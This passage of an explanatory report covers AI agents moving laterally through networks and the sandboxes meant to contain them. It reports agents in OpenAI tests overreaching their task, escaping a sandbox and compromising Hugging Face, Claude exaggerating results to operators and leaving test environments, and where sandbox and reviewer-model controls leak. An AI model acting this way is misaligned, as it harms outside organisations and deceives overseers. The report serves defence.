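The strongest objection to generalising from the incident is that OpenAI had deliberately removed the usual safeguards. OpenAI later tested how often a model would compromise systems outside its task during ExploitGym. Using the production version of Codex and its standing instructions could reduce the rate to less than 1% of what it was with the simpler instructions used in research. In other preliminary tests, the second model that reviews Codex's requests for extra permissions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

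A hundredfold reduction suggests that ordinary Codex users should not expect their agents to behave like this. But OpenAI does not give the absolute rates, and it says that the rate "can" fall this far, which may describe the best result. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 attackers, seven would have remained. They would have made fewer discoveries to share, but METR attributes both the leaked tokens and the first disclosure of production credentials to a single agent.

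Agents can also run without the safeguards. OpenAI removed them for a sensible reason, and other developers that test hacking ability will want to do the same. An outsider who steals a model or downloads an unrestricted one can leave them out. The tests measured overreach by an agent with a difficult task, so they do not establish how the same agent would behave if it were following instructions in hostile text.

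With those limits, the case supports all four premises of the argument. The agents overreached with no attacker involved. They had a route out through the package server and, at first, a shared credential. They chose their own targets and found their own paths through a real company's network, where no weaknesses had been planted for practice. They got through despite several controls, including an outbound block that worked as intended.

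The intrusion is much weaker evidence of how likely such incidents are elsewhere. The models had exceptional hacking skills, were working on a hacking test, and had budgets that let some of them run for days. A company with one coding agent on each programmer's laptop has no comparable group of agents working together, and its agents mostly have tasks they can finish. It may still have a package server that many agents share, and old tokens that nobody has revoked.

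The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, considered the attack's speed and autonomy new but its techniques familiar. That seems right for the movement through Hugging Face, since human intruders have long used leaked tokens, overly broad permissions and stolen VPN keys. OpenAI likewise concludes that least privilege, segmentation and strong authentication matter as much as before.

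The escape from OpenAI's sandbox fits less well, because the agents found previously unknown vulnerabilities there. Willison (2026) notes that the release notes for one Artifactory update credit OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities, although its staff may have found some of them during the investigation. The types of flaw were familiar, but a company cannot patch a particular flaw before anyone has discovered it. It can still limit in advance what an intruder gains by taking over the Artifactory server, which on OpenAI's network was the boundary between the agents and the internet.

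## Agents moving between machines in other intrusions and in tests

The agents that broke into Hugging Face chose their own target, but in most other known intrusions involving agents, a person chose the target and used the agents as tools. Like the accounts that Anthropic banned, these cases are useful mainly as evidence about whether an agent with access to one machine can reach others. Controlled tests address the same question under known conditions.

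### What people decided and what agents decided

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude Code for espionage. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and reports that it targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. The operators persuaded Claude to take part by posing as security professionals testing defences.

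Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and gave approval at a few points, including before Claude used stolen credentials to move to other systems. Once it had approval, Claude worked out for itself which credentials opened which systems. In Anthropic's example of the first stages of an attack, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

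Claude also exaggerated its success. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it is probably a smaller one now, since newer models can finish long simulated attacks without anyone checking their work.

A year later, a criminal used agents to break into a company's network in less than ten hours as part of a ransomware attack. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a similar division of labour, in which the attacker set the objectives and made the important decisions while specialised agents carried them out and shared what they found. The agents got from a public-facing service to the company's source code, its store of passwords and keys, and its cloud AI services, which the attacker then used for further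 activity. Protections against unapproved changes did stop the attacker's attempt to plant a back door in the code that configures the company's cloud systems.

Unit 42 counted more than 50 ATT&CK techniques in this intrusion but does not report how many machines the attacker reached, so it is hard to compare the attack's extent with that of the Hugging Face agents. Unit 42's responders had an unusually full account of the damage because the attacker had told an agent to leave the company an 80-page report on the company's weaknesses.

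Unit 42 tracked a larger group of campaigns in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026). *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports that there were more than ten between July and September 2026, against governments, hotels, manufacturers and others. In each campaign, a person obtained the initial access and set a goal, such as finding the payment system. The agent then explored the network, collected credentials and moved between machines. In one case, the agent used stolen credentials to move from a Linux server to a Windows server, and within half an hour it had placed malicious scripts in more than 40 locations. Another agent tried five ways to gain more privileges after earlier attempts had failed.

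The agents in these campaigns did not need a person to pick each machine, which is good evidence that they can find and use a path between machines once a person has got them into the network, as happened in every campaign.

### How investigators infer that an agent was involved

Anthropic could see Claude's part in the GTG-1002 campaign because it runs the model. Most investigators see only the commands that reach the victim's machines and have to infer who or what wrote them.

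Clark (2026), who directs threat research at the cloud security vendor Sysdig, sets out this kind of inference in detail in *AI agent at the wheel*. On 10 May 2026 an intruder exploited a known flaw in an internet-facing server that ran Marimo, a program for writing and running code in a web browser. The intruder used credentials from that server to access a cloud account, which held a key to a gateway server. From there the intruder reached an internal database and copied its contents.

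Clark does not claim that an agent chose the target or got into the first server. He argues that one directed the later stages, for four reasons:

- The intruder guessed at the structure of a database that nothing on the gateway server identified.
- A planning note in Chinese appeared among the commands.
- The commands arranged their output for a program to read, not a person.
- Passwords and names from the output of one step turned up in the next.

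He accepts that a well-written script could show some of these signs, but thinks the combination rules out both a script and a person at a keyboard. The whole visit to the gateway server and database lasted 113 seconds.

It is also possible that a language model wrote the script in advance. Such a script might well contain a stray planning note and a wrong guess about the database, but it would have more trouble choosing the right key from a list it had only just received. Clark concedes that a script with enough code to interpret its own results could do this too. An agent is still the more likely explanation. Clark does not say whether the network belonged to a customer or was a decoy that Sysdig had set up to attract intruders. A decoy may have been easier to move through than a real company's network. In *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane*, Clark also attributes a second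 intrusion, on 29 May, to an agent. That intruder used the same flaw, escaped from a container and obtained credentials for a Kubernetes cluster.

Some of the evidence in the ransomware case is weaker because it comes from the attacker, who had reason to sound formidable while negotiating a ransom. The attacker told Unit 42 during those negotiations that agents had done the work. However, Unit 42 also found supporting traces, including files that agents had used to pass information to one another.

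### What the public record leaves out

Almost all of these accounts come from companies with something to sell. Unit 42's parent company and Sysdig sell defences, and Anthropic argues that its models are crucial for cyber defence. This affects which cases they publish and how they title them, though it doesn't make their facts wrong. For example, Unit 42 titled one account *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), but EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) reports that human operators ran the 25 operations it covers.

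Firms that respond to incidents also mostly see attacks that worked, and the few published figures that include failures vary widely. In the campaign EconoTimes describes, the attackers gained access or retrieved data at 10 of at least 19 organisations. In another campaign, in July 2026, attackers used a mix of agents and manual work to try to exploit more than 460 targets. IT Brew reports that Unit 42 could confirm only three successes, or about 0.7%. Some successes may have gone unnoticed, but the rates probably differ mainly because the attackers put different amounts of effort into each target. Attackers who try hundreds of targets can abandon each one quickly, whereas those in the first campaign had chosen particular organisations in fields such as defence policy and semiconductors.

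The best count of attempts comes from Anthropic's review, after the Hugging Face intrusion, of 141,006 test runs in which a model might have been able to reach the internet. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude had left the test environment and compromised the real systems of three organisations, according to Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos. If each incident was a single run, the rate is about one in 47,000 runs. Few of the runs may have given the model any reason to attack outside systems, so the rate could be much higher for agents doing hacking tasks.

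Only 3%, or about 12, of the 405 samples of AI-enabled malware in Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) had appeared in real production environments. Most of the rest came from research or security testing. This figure is weak evidence about the threat from agents, however, because an agent can run on the attacker's own computer and use ordinary tools, without putting any AI on the victim's machines.

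### The Cathedral dispute

In October 2026 Cathedral, a start-up that sells AI security tools, announced that its agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged limited access to its sales, human resources and IT systems. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reports that the researchers reached meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and Slack messages. Anthropic said the researchers did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day.

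The 12-hour figure leaves out some of the work. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on The Washington Post, quotes Anthropic as saying that Cathedral first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. The researchers then turned to business software from outside suppliers, which had weaknesses and was connected to Anthropic's systems. If this is right, the agents got in through the suppliers' software.

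Cathedral had been working under Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic accuses it of breaking the programme's rules, failing to disclose everything it did and exaggerating the implications for national security. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Both have an interest in how the episode looks, since Cathedral needs customers and Anthropic needs to keep its customers' trust. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for The Washington Post. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem that many companies share, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

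The case is strong evidence that agents can help people find a path into a well-resourced company through connected software. It is weaker evidence that agents can do this on their own, because it is unclear how closely Cathedral's researchers directed them.

### Tests on cyber ranges

A cyber range is a practice network with hosts, services and weaknesses. Tests on a range avoid two problems with intrusion reports because the testers know exactly how much help the agent had and count its failures. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the best-known series.

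AISI's range The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 hosts in four subnetworks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also from AISI, divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. The agent starts with access to the network and standard security tools, and gets no human help. According to LLM Pentest Papers, AISI used this range and a smaller one, Cooling Tower, to compare seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026.

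In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range The Last Ones. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on the hardest, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls. Its designers had not deliberately planted a route for the agent to find, so the models had to discover their own. The table also includes results from the news site Tokenfeed for the two older ranges.

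| Range | What it simulates | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network; 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs; a later version finished 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system; 7 steps | The later version of Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs |
| Zero Energy | A better-defended company network | GPT-6.2 Astra finished 12 of 12 runs; GPT-5.6 Sol finished none |

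The model succeeded in all twelve runs. This is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would do this only about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so the true rate is probably higher. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. However, a mistake in the set-up had given the model a head start, and AISI had turned off the safeguards that would normally block such requests.

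Older academic results now understate what agents can do. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), the best models succeeded in half of the exercises that required moving through several connected hosts. Those models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old.

AISI has also tried models on a real cloud platform. One model found a five-step chain that would let an ordinary user move laterally and read other users' data. It used less than £150 worth of tokens (the units of text that developers charge for). AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The ability to combine individually minor weaknesses would help attackers as well as defenders who run the search first.

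### What the ranges leave out

In July 2026 AISI said its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive software, and penalties for setting off alerts. Zero Energy has better security controls but still had no security team watching. An agent on a range can therefore try a credential on every machine it finds, whereas in a company this might lock the account and alert an administrator.

Even a small chance of detection at each step adds up over a long attack. Suppose defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and removing the agent at each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. An agent that could otherwise complete every step would finish only 19% of the time (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). This assumes that defenders remove the agent as soon as they notice it. If they take an hour to respond, a fast agent may finish the attack first, even if they notice it early.

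Ranges also lack ordinary users, which could make them easier or harder than real networks. Employees turn off laptops, change passwords and report odd behaviour, all of which can interrupt an intruder. But they also leave credentials in old files, and their harmless activity makes an intruder harder to spot.

A model that scores poorly on a range can still be dangerous. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, yet agents running on it took part in the attack on Hugging Face, where they could use what other agents had discovered. AISI notes that when a model stalls partway through a range, the result does not show whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. A person helping the model could make up for either.

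### How much faster the attacks are

Network intrusions were speeding up before agents became common. Palo Alto Networks, Unit 42's parent company, found that the average time from initial access to data theft fell from nine days in 2021 to two days in 2024, according to CXO Insight ME. In one in five of the 2024 cases, it took less than an hour. CSO Online's *Cyber attacks enabled by basic failings, Palo Alto analysis finds* (2026) covers a later set of 750 incidents, in which the fastest attacks took 72 minutes, down from nearly five hours. The 72 minutes must describe a group of fast attacks and not the single fastest, since many earlier attacks took under an hour.

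The Marimo intrusion was about as fast. Clark puts it at under an hour, but his timestamps span 69 minutes. The intruder started collecting credentials 62 minutes before using them on the cloud account. The rest of the attack, from the cloud account to the copied database, took less than six minutes. The agent was very fast once it started, but many attacks that people had carried out without an agent were at least as fast overall.

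Other comparisons depend on the baseline. Unit 42 estimates that the ten-hour ransomware intrusion would have taken human teams about two weeks. The agents were about 34 times faster if that means two weeks around the clock, but about eight times faster if it means ten eight-hour working days. Palo Alto Networks also simulated a ransomware attack with AI at every stage, which took 25 minutes, and called this a hundredfold increase in speed. That is roughly right compared with the two-day average, but the simulation was less than two and a half times as fast as a one-hour attack.

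In one of the campaigns Faisal describes, the median gap between commands fell from 23.9 seconds when a person was in control to 1.4 seconds when the agent took over. The attack as a whole was not necessarily 17 times faster, because much of an intrusion is spent waiting for programs to finish or for a person to decide what to do next. An agent in another campaign ran about 800 different commands in 140 active minutes, or roughly one every ten seconds, and a third campaign took 12 days to pass 8,000 commands.

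### New attacks or cheaper ones

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes "a new paradigm of machine-speed intrusions" by attackers who have adopted agent software built for security testing. Rubin of Unit 42 told CyberScoop that companies' existing defences were not necessarily built for attacks this fast. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC said organisations must reassess their resilience.

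Others think agents mainly make known attacks easier. Clark describes the change as one of "cost, not capability", and Palo Alto Networks' *Incident Response Report* (2026) likewise emphasises that attackers need less of their own time to run ransomware at scale. Andy Piazza, also of Unit 42, said in 2026 that AI-assisted attacks did not yet require organisations to redesign their defences. McKerchar similarly calls the Hugging Face intrusion a story about containment more than about attackers.

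The intrusions mostly support the second view. The ransomware attacker needed no previously unknown flaw, GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and the Marimo server had a flaw its owner could have patched. All three intrusions then spread through credentials the agents found during the attack. Removing those credentials would have made the attack harder for a person as well as for an agent.

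Lower costs can change who gets attacked. An attack is worth attempting when its chance of success multiplied by the attacker's gain from a success is greater than the cost of trying. Suppose a small firm's data is worth $20,000 to a criminal and an attack on it has a 1% chance of success. An attempt is then worth $200 on average. A human expert who charges $2,000 for 20 hours of work would be too expensive, but an agent that costs $50 would not. The firm would become a worthwhile target even if the agent's attack were identical to the expert's.

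The Zero Energy result is harder to describe as only a cost saving, because the models found routes that the range's designers had not planned. Human experts also find unplanned routes, but few people have that expertise, and a criminal group can run many copies of a model at once.

Attackers may also soon depend less on the companies behind the best models. Anthropic ended GTG-1002's use of Claude by banning its accounts, but a developer can't do this with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an open-weight model whose weights were released in November matched a closed model from June on three better-defended ranges. Neither model finished AISI's hardest range, but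 if the gap stays the same, an open-weight model could do so by the middle of 2027.

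## Sandboxes and what they isolate

A company cannot stop outsiders from running capable models, but it can restrict the agents on its own machines. A sandbox enforces those restrictions regardless of the model's output. It removes edges at the starting point of the graph of machines and credentials described earlier. A hijacked agent may detect the payroll server but have no route to it, or no credential that works there.

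Sandboxes vary in how fully they separate the code inside from the host's files, processes, kernel, network connections and credentials. Programs rely on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, start processes and send data. If sandboxed code shares the host's kernel, a flaw in that kernel may let that code take over the whole machine. Credentials are easy to overlook because a sandbox protects only the ones kept out of it. According to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, sandboxed processes often inherit keys and tokens from the user's environment even when the task doesn't require them.

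### Four kinds of sandbox

The lightest kind of sandbox is the operating-system process sandbox. The program runs on the user's ordinary system, and the kernel applies extra limits to it and to every process it starts. Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt, which is built into macOS, or a Linux tool called bubblewrap. The limits can hold even when the code inside seems to have full rights. *Run Modes*, from the documentation for the code editor Cursor, explains that its agent's sandboxed commands on Linux run as root, the administrator account, inside the sandbox without gaining administrator rights over the rest of the machine.

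An ordinary container shares the host's kernel. Some containers add a second kernel, such as gVisor, an ordinary program that handles the container's requests so that the code inside does not use the host's kernel directly. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and software called a hypervisor isolates it from the host. NVIDIA prefers gVisor to a fully shared kernel but warns that it may offer weaker guarantees than a virtual machine. Virtual machines use more computing power, but NVIDIA considers the overhead modest compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model.

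| Type | What an intruder with full rights inside still cannot touch | What could let the intruder out |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Files outside the permitted folders (to change them); the network, except through a filter | A flaw in the shared kernel |
| Container | The host's processes, and any files the host has not shared | A flaw in the shared kernel |
| Container with its own user-space kernel | The same, and the host's kernel directly | A flaw in the user-space kernel |
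| Virtual machine | The host's kernel, processes and unshared files | A flaw in the hypervisor |

The table assumes a sensible configuration. Any of the four can also fail through a folder or service that someone deliberately left open.

The container breakout at OpenAI in July 2026 shows why the shared kernel matters. OpenAI's outbound block held against a direct attempt by an agent in full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, which shows the value of putting controls where the intruder has no rights. Anthropic applies the same principle in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, which runs code in a virtual machine with six main isolation mechanisms. Anthropic expects two of them to survive an intruder with full rights inside the virtual machine, because the host enforces them. The other four depend on the virtual machine's own kernel, which such an intruder would control.

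### How a sandbox handles three requests

Suppose Dana turns on Claude Code's sandbox and asks the agent to run a project's tests. Hostile text in the project leads the agent to look for a key in her home folder and contact an outsider's server. Anthropic's documentation explains which component can block each action.

1. **Running a command.** The model returns a request for a shell command, and the harness checks it against its permission rules. If a rule forbids the command, the harness refuses it. In the sandbox's automatic mode, the harness approves most other commands without asking Dana. The operating system then starts the command under the sandbox's limits, which also cover any process the command starts.
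2. **Reading the key.** With the default settings, nothing refuses. Sandboxed commands can read almost the whole disk, including files that contain credentials. If an administrator has put the key off limits in the sandbox settings, the kernel refuses the read. The agent's built-in file-reading tool runs outside the sandbox, so the harness has to refuse that one, using its permission rules.
3. **Contacting the new server.** The command has no direct route to the network and has to go through a proxy on Dana's laptop, outside the sandbox. The proxy's list of permitted sites starts empty, so in the ordinary interactive mode Claude Code asks Dana. Under a stricter setting, the proxy refuses without asking.

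A program that ignores the proxy cannot connect, because the kernel gives it no other way out. Ordinary SSH logins therefore fail, even to a server on the permitted list. This protects Dana's office well, since an agent that has read her SSH key still can't use it from the sandbox to log in to the file server in the usual way.

When the sandbox blocks a command, the model can request to run it again outside the sandbox. Dana or, in another mode, a second model then reviews the request. Unless an administrator turns this option off, the sandbox's protection depends on the reviewer's judgement.

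### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic has built a different kind of sandbox for each of its main products, and comparing them shows how much usefulness a company gives up to limit the damage an agent can do.

Claude runs the code it writes on claude.ai on Anthropic's servers, in a gVisor container that lasts for one session. It cannot open files on the user's computer, so a hijacked agent could damage little that belongs to the user, but it also can't fix a program on the user's laptop. Anthropic says most of the security work for this product was traditional, because it involved protecting the company's own infrastructure and isolating customers from one another.

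Claude Code runs on the programmer's machine because it has to work with the files, tools and services there. Anthropic at first let it read freely but required approval before it changed a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Requiring approval made sense for programmers, who can usually tell what a command does. Anthropic later added a process sandbox, in which commands can change files in the project without approval.

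Claude Cowork is for people who may not be able to judge whether a command is safe, so Anthropic runs its work in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The agent can access a folder the user chooses, and an administrator can limit which folders are available. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, in the computer's password store. A hijacked agent could ruin everything in the chosen folder, but it should not be able to access the rest of the disk unless the user adds connectors.

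Anthropic originally ran the whole agent inside this virtual machine, so no component outside it could grant a command an exception. But the product stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent loop outside and left only code execution inside. It says this had little effect on security. Anthropic also moved out local MCP servers, programs that connect an agent to additional tools, because they were difficult to audit in the virtual machine and some needed to interact with other programs on the computer. Moving the servers seems riskier than moving the agent loop, since a server outside the virtual machine can act on the computer directly. Anthropic leaves it to administrators to decide which servers to allow.

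### Approval fatigue

Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission prompts. Anthropic also reports that users paid less attention to each prompt as the number grew, a pattern it calls approval fatigue, and that the problem appeared within weeks of launch. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people were careless, because most commands from a coding agent are harmless.

The process sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%, which saved people time but does not show that they became more careful. Suppose a programmer who used to see 100 prompts a day and refuse seven now sees 16. If the sandbox removed only prompts the programmer would have approved, all seven refusals would be among those 16. The approval rate would fall from 93% to 56%, and each prompt would deserve real thought. If the sandbox removed good and bad requests in equal proportion, the rate would still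 be 93%, and the programmer might keep approving prompts without much thought. Anthropic has not published the approval rate after the change.

Experience doesn't clearly solve the problem either. Anthropic found that experienced users let the agent act without approval about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted it more often. They seem to watch the overall direction of the work instead of each step. This is harder when commands are long or several agents run at once.

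A second model can take over the reviewing, as in Claude Code's auto mode. That model wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands but stops only about 83% of overeager actions. If misses were independent, an agent that tried five such actions would get at least one past the reviewer 61% of the time (1 − 0.83⁵). Anthropic therefore describes auto mode as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for the sandbox.

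### NVIDIA's recommendations

The most detailed independent advice comes from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them. NVIDIA considers three controls mandatory:

- Block network connections except to known, approved destinations.
- Block changes to files outside the project folder.
- Block changes to the agent's own configuration files, wherever they are.

The second rule exists because computers run some files automatically, for example when a user opens a shell. An intruder who can alter one of these files may get code to run later, outside the sandbox. Configuration files carry a similar risk, since they can make the harness start other programs or give the agent instructions that persist into later sessions. NVIDIA would not let even a user's approval override this rule, so users who want to change the configuration would have to edit the files themselves.

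NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce these limits because a harness can check only the command it starts. Once that command starts another program, the harness can't control what that program does, so an attacker can use an approved tool to launch a forbidden one. The kernel applies the sandbox's limits to both programs.

NVIDIA also recommends using a virtual machine, keeping unneeded credentials out of the sandbox, blocking reads outside the project, and running the whole code editor inside the sandbox. It advises destroying and rebuilding sandboxes regularly, because a sandbox that runs for months collects old credentials and code from finished projects, which an intruder could use.

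Blocking reads is only a recommendation, presumably because an intruder who cannot send a key out gains less from reading it. This reasoning is weaker for lateral movement, because a hijacked agent that can connect to a machine that accepts the key can use it there without sending it out.

### What the main coding agents do by default

Whether a newly installed agent is already confined to its project depends on the product. UT Austin's teaching slides, *Permissions and sandboxing*, list the assumption that it is as a common misunderstanding.

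| Agent | Sandbox for shell commands | Where sandboxed commands can write | Network access from inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off until someone turns it on | The project and a temporary folder | No site approved in advance |
| Codex | On | The project and temporary folders | Off |
| Cursor | On for commands that can run in it | The project and temporary folders | A built-in list of sites for software development |
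| Zed | On | The project, except its version-control records | Off |

The Codex entries follow OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. OpenAI's newer permissions guide, *权限*, describes the same boundary and adds that having a model review requests instead of the user does not enlarge the sandbox. The Cursor entries describe Auto-review, which became the recommended mode in May 2026. Zed, another code editor with an agent, gives the danger to "any machines you can reach over the network" as one reason for sandboxing the agent.

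These defaults meet NVIDIA's first two mandatory rules better than its third. When enabled, Claude Code's sandbox protects the files that the agent loads its settings, skills and connectors from. Codex makes its configuration folders read-only. Cursor protects its settings files but leaves its folders for rules, skills and agents writable, which falls short of NVIDIA's standard.

These sandboxes are weakest at restricting reads. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read nearly the whole disk, Zed's lets them read most of it, and Cursor's lets them read outside the project unless someone changes the setting. Cursor added a stricter option only in October 2026. By default, all three agents can therefore read a forgotten key in an old project folder, even when sandboxed.

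Companies can set stricter rules than the products do. OpenAI requires its own staff to run Codex in a sandbox without open-ended outbound access. Anthropic's settings let an administrator force the sandbox on and prevent Claude Code from starting if the sandbox isn't available. Without the second setting, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed when a required component is missing or when it is installed on Windows outside a Linux environment.

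### Where sandboxes leak

**Shared folders.** An agent needs write access to the project to do its work, so the sandbox cannot protect the project itself. If a hijacked agent inserts hostile code there and nobody notices, the code may later run outside the sandbox, on the programmer's account or the company's build server. An attack can therefore reach other machines without the agent breaking out of its sandbox. Anthropic reduces the damage in Cowork by letting users share a folder as read-only, or with permission to edit files but not delete them. The software also has to check where a path leads before allowing access, because a link inside a permitted folder can point to a file outside it.

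The protection for configuration files has gaps too. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes a tool that runs all of Claude Code in a process sandbox. On Linux, the tool identifies the sensitive files to protect at startup, so it may miss any the agent creates later. Anthropic advises users to review the writable folders after an agent has worked unattended.

**Exceptions.** Some programs do not work in a sandbox, so products let users exempt them. Anthropic says that Docker, a popular tool for running containers, is incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox. Exempting it gives every Docker command the full rights of the user's account. Users may also not realise that if they have told Claude Code always to allow a command, that permission still applies when the agent retries the command outside the sandbox.

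NVIDIA argues that products should never remember approvals for actions that break the sandbox's rules, because an attacker may later exploit a permission the user granted for a good reason. Claude Code does offer to remember approval for a website. This reduces approval fatigue but leaves the website accessible in future sessions, including any in which an attacker has hijacked the agent.

A shell sandbox may not cover an agent's helper programs. In Claude Code, local connectors and hooks (commands that the harness runs automatically at certain points) run outside the shell sandbox with the user's full access. Bolin noted that Codex's sandbox similarly does not cover tools from other sources. Anthropic therefore says that the shell sandbox alone is not enough for an agent working unattended, and recommends running the whole program in a larger sandbox, container or virtual machine.

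A container does not protect what is inside it from the agent running there. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs without its own sandbox in a development container, a malicious project can steal anything available there, including Codex's credentials. A container that holds a key to the production database is therefore a poor place to run an agent, even if it is well isolated from the host.

Anthropic reports that the standard parts of its sandboxes, including gVisor and the hypervisors, have been dependable, but the outbound filter it wrote itself failed. Skilled attackers have probed the standard parts for years, while few outsiders had tested the filter. Avoiding custom components doesn't always prevent failures, though. OpenAI's package server was a commercial product from an outside supplier, and it failed too.

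### OpenAI's move to virtual machines

Before the July intrusion, OpenAI gave each training or test run its own container and controlled the container's network access separately. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had tested and validated this sandbox.

OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted code from models to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) extends the requirement for stronger isolation to software that an attacker could compromise through a model's output. Hugging Face's dataset workers show why this extension matters, since they ran no agent but processed files that agents had prepared.

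The agents' containers were already inside virtual machines during the July escape, but this did not stop the agents from reaching the internet through a service that OpenAI had made available on purpose. In response, OpenAI now applies independent layers of network controls at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster for high-risk runs. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still contact, so that agents can no longer get around the sandbox by taking over one of them.

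Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused the use of its most advanced models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, but in mid-August many runs were still waiting to move to the new environment. Few companies would accept such delays for ordinary programming work, and they have less need to, since most of their agents are not being tested on their hacking ability. Still, OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises outside developers who run agents to use isolated computing such as virtual machines, with separate environments for users who must not share data.

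### Human approval and enforced boundaries

The case for human approval is that people have context a sandbox lacks. Dana can tell that the competitor's address in a command is unrelated to her project, and Omar knows whether he would have let the agent use his key. A sandbox applies the same rules to every request, so it will block a legitimate download from an unfamiliar site and allow a harmful change inside the project folder.

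If blocked requests repeatedly cause an agent to fail at ordinary work, its user has a good reason to turn the sandbox off. Cursor found that its agent would keep trying the same blocked command until the company changed the harness to explain the sandbox's limits.

Human approval fails in the cases that matter most for lateral movement. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, an employee personally gave Claude the prompt that made it steal credentials, and someone who trusts a prompt will probably approve its steps. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outbound connections would have stopped the theft. People are also too slow to check an agent that issues a command every few seconds, and approval records suggest that they rarely refuse.

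NVIDIA's compromise is the most convincing. The company using the agent blocks some actions, such as opening the most sensitive files, and no user can override those blocks. The agent works freely inside the project, and a short list permits the actions it regularly needs outside it. The sandbox refuses everything else unless a person approves that particular request. People then make only the few decisions that need their knowledge, and a mistaken approval cannot expose the most sensitive files.

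## Limits on outbound traffic and on credentials

Most agents need some network access and at least one credential to do their jobs, so a sandbox usually has to limit these rather than remove them. Egress control (rules on which outbound connections a machine or sandbox may make) limits where an agent can connect, and credential limits restrict what it can do once connected. An edge in the graph of machines described earlier needs both an open route and a working credential, so removing either one removes the edge.

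### Default deny

A default-deny rule blocks every outbound connection that is not on an allowlist. If Dana's coding agent needs to reach only its model and one package registry, the list has two entries. If the agent then follows an instruction to contact an outsider's server, the connection fails, even if nobody has identified that server as hostile.

Network rules that limit an agent's outbound traffic should be kept where the agent cannot change them. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the service Amazon uses to run sandboxes for training coding agents. A separate setup program installs the network rules as each sandbox starts, and the container that runs the agent's commands does not have permission to change them.

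It is also worth testing whether the rule exists. Yan and colleagues checked six running sandboxes labeled as having no outbound access, and all six could reach the internet. The label worked only in sandboxes created by a modified version of the sandbox-creation software, and the ordinary version had created these six. The service now refuses to apply the label unless it also installs the rule. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) went further when they tested coding agents under security restrictions. Before each run, their software attempted forbidden actions from inside the sandbox and discarded the sandbox if any succeeded.

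### What a filter can check

The simplest filters check only the address and port of a connection. This works badly for outside services, because their addresses change and people identify them by domain name. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a proposed design for running agents on Kubernetes, therefore recommends rules based on names. However, looking up a name sends a message out of the sandbox, and an attacker can hide data in that message, so NVIDIA advises limiting lookups to trusted servers.

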